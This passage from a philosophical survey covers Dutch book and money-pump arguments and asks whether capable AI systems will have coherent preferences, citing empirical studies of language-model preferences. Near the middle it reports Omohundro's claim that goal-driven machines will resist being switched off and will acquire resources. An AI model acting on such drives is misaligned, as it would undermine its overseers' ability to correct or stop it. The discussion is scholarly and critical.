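In *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997), Maher criticised Christensen's argument and similar ones by Howson and Urbach and by Hellman. As Weatherson summarises the result in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, these arguments tend to beg the question against their most interesting opponents.

For example, suppose that Nora knows nothing about a bent coin. Her credence is 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails, because she thinks confidence should be low when evidence is thin. If she sells a $1 bet on each for 40 cents, she is certain to lose 20 cents. But she can deny that her credences make these sales fair, since selling the bet on heads means risking 60 cents to win 40, and she isn't 60% confident of tails. Anyone who calls the sale fair is making the assumption that Hedden pointed out, that her two credences add up to 1, which she denies.

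In 2004, Christensen restricted the link between credences and bets to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. If incoherent credences are defective in these agents, he argued, they are defective in everyone. The restriction excludes people who need a particular sum for the bus, but Nora could be a simple agent and still object to selling the bets on the bent coin. Vineberg adds that a simple agent's credences and preferences together lead her to a sure loss. It doesn't follow that the credences alone are defective, or that they would be defective in someone with other preferences.

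Weatherson accepts Maher's criticism of Christensen but argues that it applies equally to Maher's own argument, which relies on a representation theorem. This suggests that nobody has yet found a way to argue from preferences to probabilistic credences without assuming something a serious opponent would reject.

Vineberg thinks the Dutch book argument still shows that an agent with incoherent credences who evaluates bets by their expected value has a self-defeating way of evaluating her options. By her own standards, she should accept each bet in a set that is certain to lose overall. This is a fault whether or not anyone takes advantage of it. Her account makes sense of the diagnostic reading, but the fault now lies in the combination of credences and evaluations. It would take a further argument to show that a rational person must connect the two in this way.

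### When coherent agents lose

If openness to loss were a fault in itself, nobody with faultless preferences would be open to loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes several people who seem to be counterexamples.

In "Satan's Apple", Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she does better to take the first piece, whatever she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

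If Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, her mistake is easy to find. She is choosing a complete plan, and taking nothing is better than taking everything. If there were finitely many pieces, there would be a best plan, and it would include every piece worth taking regardless of what she did about the rest. With infinitely many pieces there is no best plan, because she could always improve on a finite number by taking one more. So she can't infer that she should take every piece from the fact that each piece is worth taking, and she should instead pick some large finite number.

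But suppose she decides about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour, and is always certain her present choice won't influence her later ones. She can plan to stop after a million pieces, but when she gets there, taking one more is still better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to a team of infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. None of them can keep her in the Garden by refusing his own piece. On this view, she is ruined because she can't bind herself to a plan, not because she is irrational.

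In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the principle behind this defence, that ruin doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The job candidate could also use it to blame his trouble on a lack of self-control, since he would have kept his contract for free if he could have bound himself to refuse the dean's later offers.

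The philosopher Vann McGee designed an infinite Dutch book for people whose utilities have no upper limit. A bookie will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers a series of bets on how long this takes. Suppose that every dollar is worth as much to the bettor as the last:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
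| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 | 0 | 25 cents |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 | 0 | 12.5 cents |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −$22 | +$45 | 6.25 cents |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$46 | about 3 cents |
| All bets | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

The pattern continues forever. After the first bet, the bettor is half as likely to win each bet as to lose it, but would win more than twice as much. Every bet therefore has a positive expected value, but someone who takes them all loses a dollar no matter when the first tails comes. (If it never comes, which has probability 0, the first bet loses a dollar.) The first n bets are worth a total of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on average, so taking one more is always an improvement, just as it was for Eve. The prizes must grow without limit, so the trap wouldn't work on someone whose utilities were bounded.

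### What foresight can do

Gustafsson responds to cases like these by arguing that agents who maximise expected utility avoid exploitation, even in an infinite series of offers, if they use foresight.

Foresight does solve some of the puzzles. In one called "Trumped", a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. At the end of that day he gets the same offer again, and if he accepts, he spends another day in Hell before going to Heaven. If he accepts every time, he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the story doesn't specify what happens if he refuses. If a refusal ends the offers, stopping on any day is better than never stopping, though no day is the best one to stop. A man who foresees that he would otherwise accept forever therefore has a good reason to refuse and go to Heaven.

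Another puzzle involves only two trades. Bill has a lottery ticket, A, with an infinite expected value. For a cent he can exchange it for ticket B, which has a 3/7 chance of paying twice as much as A and a 4/7 chance of paying half as much, except that if A pays $1, B pays $2. Whatever A pays, B is worth more on average, so he trades. But A is likewise worth more on average whatever B pays, because the same chances hold with the tickets reversed, so he pays another cent to get A back. If he had known about both offers, he could have compared ticket A with the same ticket less two cents, and kept what he had. Gustafsson's theory doesn't strictly cover Bill, because it applies only to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, but his advice to look ahead is sound.

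Eve's case is harder because refusing a piece doesn't end the offers. If she expects to take infinitely many later pieces whatever she does now, she can foresee that refusing this one would only leave her with less apple. She also has no last piece from which to start backward induction. On Arntzenius and colleagues' analysis, looking ahead protects her only if she thinks her choice now will affect her later ones, for instance if refusing the first piece would lead her to refuse the rest.

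Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) consider several solutions to such cases in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, and conclude that if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. This seems right for arguments that treat openness to loss as enough to prove preferences irrational, because nothing is obviously wrong with what Eve wants. One could restrict those arguments to finite series of offers, since the Upfront Money Pump needs only three, but the practical reading doesn't explain why a loss should count against someone only when the series is finite. The diagnostic reading does, because Eve ranks complete plans consistently and her trouble comes from having to coordinate infinitely many choices, while the candidate's preferences conflict even when he has only three contracts to think about.

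### Would the agent want to change?

Even if the candidate accepts this diagnosis, his preferences might not give him a reason to do anything about it. In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, Grace describes an entity that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It doesn't mind selling an apple for $1 or buying it back for $2, though together these trades leave it a dollar poorer. It is also indifferent to each of the reverse trades, which leave it a dollar richer. By combining such trades it can get from any collection of apples and dollars to any other, so it implicitly values them all equally. The inconsistency can spread to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two.

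Grace compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. An entity that can justify any evaluation can say that it would be better to become more coherent, but also that it would be better to become less coherent. She adds that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time.

A reader's comment on her post suggests why. Someone choosing between five lovely plates and the same five plus ten ugly ones might take all fifteen to have more. Choosing between those fifteen and five plates of ordinary quality, he might take the five because their average quality is higher. But he would also prefer the five lovely plates to the five ordinary ones, which completes a cycle. If he paid 25 cents for each swap, he would soon notice that he had the same plates as three swaps earlier, and stop.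 The reader thinks this is how people learn to notice when their preferences conflict.

This gives him a reason to stop trading, but not a reason to revise any particular preference. The job candidate may have a reason to revise his, if he expects to meet the dean and can't trust himself to refuse the offers in the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose he could reverse one of his preferences beforehand:

| Preference he reverses | New ranking, best first | What he gets from the dean |
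|---|---|---|
| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant | Full professorship, free |
| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate | Assistant professorship, free |
| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full | Associate professorship, free |

If he changes nothing, he will pay $20 to keep the full professorship. By his present preferences, either of the first two changes would get him something better, so he has a reason to become coherent. But choosing among the three changes means choosing among the three contracts, and his preferences over those form a cycle. If he never expects to meet the dean, he no longer has this reason to change.

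### Is coherence a requirement at all?

Perhaps people ought to be coherent whether or not they would gain from it. Daoust (2020) discusses the debate over this using requirements such as that anyone with a credence of X in a proposition should have a credence of 1 − X in its negation. Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be consistent, and that what matters for beliefs is getting at the truth. If Nora knows that a coin is fair, she should have a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. These credences are coherent, but her evidence about the coin is enough to explain why she should have them.

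John Broome takes the opposite view. According to *Coherence as Competence*, he argues that being rational just means satisfying requirements of coherence, such as not intending two things that one believes one can't do together. He is also convinced that people ought to satisfy these requirements, though Daoust reports that Broome can't find a satisfactory argument for this. Alex Worsnip, another defender of coherence requirements, treats them as separate from the demand to respond correctly to one's reasons.

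Kolodny's position is easier to defend for beliefs than for preferences. Evidence can settle how likely heads is, but decision theory doesn't assume that anything settles whether an associate professorship is better than an assistant one. If the candidate ought not to have cyclic preferences, a defender of decision theory can't explain this by saying that one of those preferences is mistaken.

It also matters what coherence requires. *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025) describes two popular views. One appeals to "wide-scope" requirements, which forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which to give up. The other appeals to some kind of guaranteed failure, such as a sure loss. The paper objects that both views count attitudes as coherent whenever they aren't incoherent, even if they are random and unrelated, and it proposes that coherent attitudes should support one another. The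 four axioms don't require this, since a person whose tastes were unrelated could satisfy them all.

Schmidt (2023), in *Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons*, argues that the fact that someone's attitudes to a question are incoherent can itself be a reason to suspend judgement about it. When Nora notices that her credences in heads and tails add up to 1.3, she learns nothing about the coin, but on this view she may have a reason to stop relying on either credence until she has thought again. This partly answers Grace's question, since incoherence could be a reason to reconsider one's attitudes without being a reason to adopt any particular ones.

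If the candidate followed the same advice and suspended judgement about whether the assistant professorship was better than the full one, his preferences would no longer form a cycle and he would have no reason to pay the dean. Oddly, he would still violate the axioms, because he would then have a preferential gap between the two contracts.

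## Will capable artificial agents have coherent preferences?

Philosophers ask whether the job candidate ought to rank his contracts, but writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope to predict what capable machines will do, so they ask whether such a machine in his position *would* come to rank them. Several have argued that capable machines will act as if they maximised expected utility.

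This prediction needs an extra premise, that whatever produces capable machines also removes the preferences that lead to losses. Showing that cyclic preferences are irrational doesn't show that they will be rare, since people have plenty of irrational preferences. The prediction does require losses to be common and large enough for someone, or some process, to do something about them, whether or not being open to loss is a fault in itself. So the rarity of exploiters is a serious objection to the prediction, though it hardly matters to the claim that cyclic preferences are a fault in themselves.

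### Omohundro's derivation

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro claimed that any system able to improve itself will end up with the design of the rational agent in economics. He explained why in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Von Neumann and Savage began with axioms that they thought a rational agent should accept, but a machine with a complicated history may not obey anyone's axioms. Omohundro thought a much stronger argument was to show that a machine is worse off if it violates them.

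Omohundro calls this loss a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up a system's resources without benefit from its own point of view. The resources are space, time, matter and energy, which almost any goal requires. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and petrol driving in circles. Omohundro also recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution would remove this habit only if such bumpers were common. He argues that a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities and repair them before they waste any resources.

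Other vulnerabilities involve bets with known chances, as in roulette, or unknown ones, as in a horse race. Omohundro says that a system without any of these kinds of vulnerability must have a utility function and a set of probabilities, and must maximise expected utility.

Thornley finds two gaps in this derivation. First, Omohundro ignores completeness. After ruling out cycles, he assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and rank every pair of options. But Iris, who can't rank the egg against the album, has no cycle in her preferences. Second, Omohundro ignores continuity. He bases his treatment of known chances on Green's argument about making book against oneself, but Green assumes continuity, along with every other axiom except independence.

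The difference between the informal and formal standards on completeness weakens the prediction more than their difference on continuity. An agent that violates continuity, like Hugh with his candy bars, may be even more single-minded than an expected utility maximiser. An agent with preferential gaps has preferences that leave some of its choices open, so knowing them helps us less in predicting what it will do.

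### From avoiding losses to pursuing goals

Omohundro wanted to predict behaviour. He argued that rational agents with almost any goal will have four "drives": to use resources efficiently, to preserve themselves, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of achieving their goals. A machine built to play chess would try not to be switched off, because it can't win games when it is off. The full prediction has three steps:

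1. Capable systems will avoid dominated choices.
2. Systems that avoid dominated choices act as if they maximise expected utility.
3. Systems that act in this way pursue goals in a recognisable way, for example by gathering resources.

Thornley disputes step 2 because no theorem supports it and an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down. Shah disputes step 3 because any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. Bales (*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, 2023) rejects a version of all three steps. His version concerns systems roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of mental tasks, and it considers guaranteed losses from a series of trades.

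On step 2, Bales relies on the lack of a true money pump for continuity. Like Hugh, a system that violates continuity may pay a fixed price to avoid a tiny risk, and Bales thinks a capable system might do this sensibly. Suppose its designers want it to promote wellbeing, and it treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. The system would then pay to reduce any chance of such suffering. A swindler could promise it infinite value for £100, but the system would have to assess whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

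Bales is more hopeful than Thornley about completeness. He suspects that an argument from exploitation succeeds if the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, rather than to find out how it decides. He doesn't develop the point, but it needs developing because gaps can also affect behaviour, as when Iris chooses differently on separate occasions.

### Is it worth being unexploitable?

The argument for step 1 is that if being exploitable makes an AI system less capable, efforts to make systems more capable should also make them harder to exploit. Engineers improve the systems, companies keep the ones that perform best, and AI systems help to train other AI systems. Bales accepts that these efforts tend to make systems harder to exploit, but he thinks the drawbacks of complete protection would probably outweigh the benefits.

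Company boards give one reason to doubt that capable agents will have coherent preferences. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and another Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a board that decides by majority vote has cyclic preferences. Yet boards keep voting even when their companies face intense competition. Perhaps hardly anyone exploits these cycles, or perhaps voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

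More intelligence might even make coherence harder. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. Bales suggests that a mind with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

Coherent preferences also offer less protection from exploitation than they seem to. To use a money pump, an exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply the goods. Someone who meets these conditions could probably exploit a perfectly coherent system too, by lying to it, threatening it, or knowing more about the stock market.

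Protection also takes engineering effort that could go into improving the system's financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly would take an impossible amount of computation if the system describes the world in much detail, though the system could approximate it. And a system with cyclic preferences may not want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it could remove the cycle by making its successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to have A instead of C, which the present system considers the worse option. This casts doubt on Omohundro's assumption that a system which discovered a vulnerability would have an incentive to remove it.

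These arguments work well against the claim that capable systems will be unexploitable in every possible situation, but less well against weaker claims. Bales himself thinks it plausible that development will push systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

In a 2015 Arbital entry, "Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent", Yudkowsky makes a claim of this weaker sort, that a system whose errors we can't detect will look coherent to us. A beginner can't find the mistakes in a grandmaster's game, although another grandmaster might. Likewise, a highly capable system may have cyclic preferences, but only where no human could find and exploit them. Bales's objections mostly don't apply to this claim, since it doesn't require the system to be coherent everywhere. But looking coherent isn't enough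 to make a system predictable. The beginner can predict that the grandmaster will win because he knows what chess players are trying to do, but he might not know what an unfamiliar machine is trying to do.

### A pressure towards coherence

Grace answers Shah's objection to step 3 by arguing that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could make some behaviour more likely. She describes three ways this might happen. A system might revise its own conflicting preferences, its makers might revise them, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones.

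Grace expects a revised system to resemble the original, with less conflict. Suppose a system is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. When revised, it is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to acquire a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades, which Shah's construction would allow. The revised system will probably also pursue its goals more effectively. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different aims wastes effort reversing its own decisions, and would achieve more under any one of them. So pressure towards coherence probably also pushes systems to pursue goals in a recognisable way.

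This is a good answer on the direction of the pressure, but it leaves the strength unknown. Grace notes that humans still choose as Clara does in Allais's problem, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, lists four conditions for a system to change from within:

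- It can detect the conflict in its preferences.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, instead of leading it to conclude that losing money must be good.
- It can alter its own preferences.

A system that fails these conditions may still change because its makers dislike its mistakes. A company whose shopping assistant wastes customers' money has good reason to fix it. But the company would then be changing the assistant's choices to match what customers want, and it is less clear that the company has a further reason to make those choices coherent.

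Bales thinks we can defend step 3 only by limiting what a system's utilities may depend on. If a system gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, regardless of when or where, it has an obvious use for more resources. We can't infer from coherence whether capable systems will have goals like that. Bales suggests looking for evidence in current techniques.

### Do language models have a single ranking?

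The systems studied most in this way are large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of them to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted utilities to the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, so a language model usually, but not always, chooses the outcome with the higher average.

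The fit improved as the language models got larger. For the largest, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose between each pair at random. Mazeika and colleagues also found that in larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

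These experiments test the formal standard. They give fairly good evidence about transitivity but weak evidence about completeness, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by how decisively and consistently a model chose. Iris would also say "A" or "B" if someone insisted, and we would need the small-improvement test to find her preferential gap. Combining the two orders can also hide a fault, because a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time and so looks perfectly indifferent.

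*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports high transitivity in choices between portfolios. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's leading models scored a perfect 1.000, and the lowest score was 0.957, for the 8B version of Qwen 3. The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option should not change how someone chooses between the other two. Despite the similar name, this condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which is about mixing lotteries.

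Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea that a model's choices reflect a single ranking plus noise. They asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations, and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. They tested whether a model that usually picks X over Y and Y over Z also picks X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain, and the violations remained when the wording and order were fixed.

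The test is stricter than a test for cycles. Suppose a model always picks $10 over $9, picks $9 over a concert ticket 60% of the time, and picks $10 over the ticket 61% of the time. It fails the test even though its choices contain no cycle. It may value the ticket very erratically, which Mazeika and colleagues allow for by letting the noise differ between outcomes. But Chawla and colleagues also found real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, a pattern that no set of average utilities can produce.

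Chawla and colleagues think that each model draws on several consistent rankings, so that its combined choices can form cycles as the board's votes do. For the runaway car, they estimate the equivalent of 1 ranking in Gemma 4 31B and almost 5 in DeepSeek-R1 14B. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) casts some doubt on this explanation. It tested choices between moral principles in 12 sets of short stories, which varied in severity and order of presentation. No model's choices fitted the pattern expected from several consistent rankings in most of its sets. A single ranking fitted the choices better, but no model passed any test of transitivity in all 12 sets.

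Evidence on the other axioms is harder to interpret. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports tests of all four axioms, but for continuity and independence the researchers told the models to maximise money. An agent that follows this instruction can hardly choose as Clara does, so these tests measure how well a model follows the instruction rather than how it weighs risks. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much they would pay for an item. In examples about flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function came close to fitting the answers. These judgements concern someone else's preferences, so the study tests neither standard for the models' own. But an assistant that relied on them could waste its user's money, as Grace's did with the gym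 membership.

### Good fit and resistance to loss

A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million sets of three. If 1% of these formed stable cycles, there would be more than 200,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. Some of the cycles that Mazeika and colleagues counted are probably noise that would disappear if someone asked the model again. An exploiter would also have to be able to trade the outcomes, and nobody can offer a model some of them, such as property rights for AIs. So we can't tell from a low rate of cycles whether a model is safe from money pumps. A poor fit doesn't show that a model is in danger either, since Thornley's policy can protect an agent with preferential gaps.

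One could test the informal standard directly by telling a model about a series of trades in advance, letting it choose, and seeing whether it pays for something it could have kept for free. Mazeika and colleagues asked about separate pairs of options, so their results can't show whether a model meets this standard.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence in models' beliefs by the losses it could cause. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock price movements, usually asking each question in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those probabilities. In one example, a model gave 40% to one range of returns and 38.33% to the next, but 81.67% to the two ranges together. Nora made the same mistake about the horses Amber and Biscuit. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents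 per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody placed any bets, and the models had no chance to refuse them.

A model may forecast badly even if betting against it yields only a small guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cautions that the apparent gains in coherence as models grow come at least partly from models becoming "more confidently degenerate". A measure of exploitability alone can't distinguish this from real improvement.

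The fitted utilities may also not describe anything the models are trying to achieve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models by the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

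The models could have done better work. When the researchers urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. So if the fitted utilities represented the models' aims, and the models believed in the sponsor, they passed up an easy way to make a preferred outcome more likely. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have seen little connection between choosing "A" or "B" and writing a good essay. But they took some account of the prize, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful.
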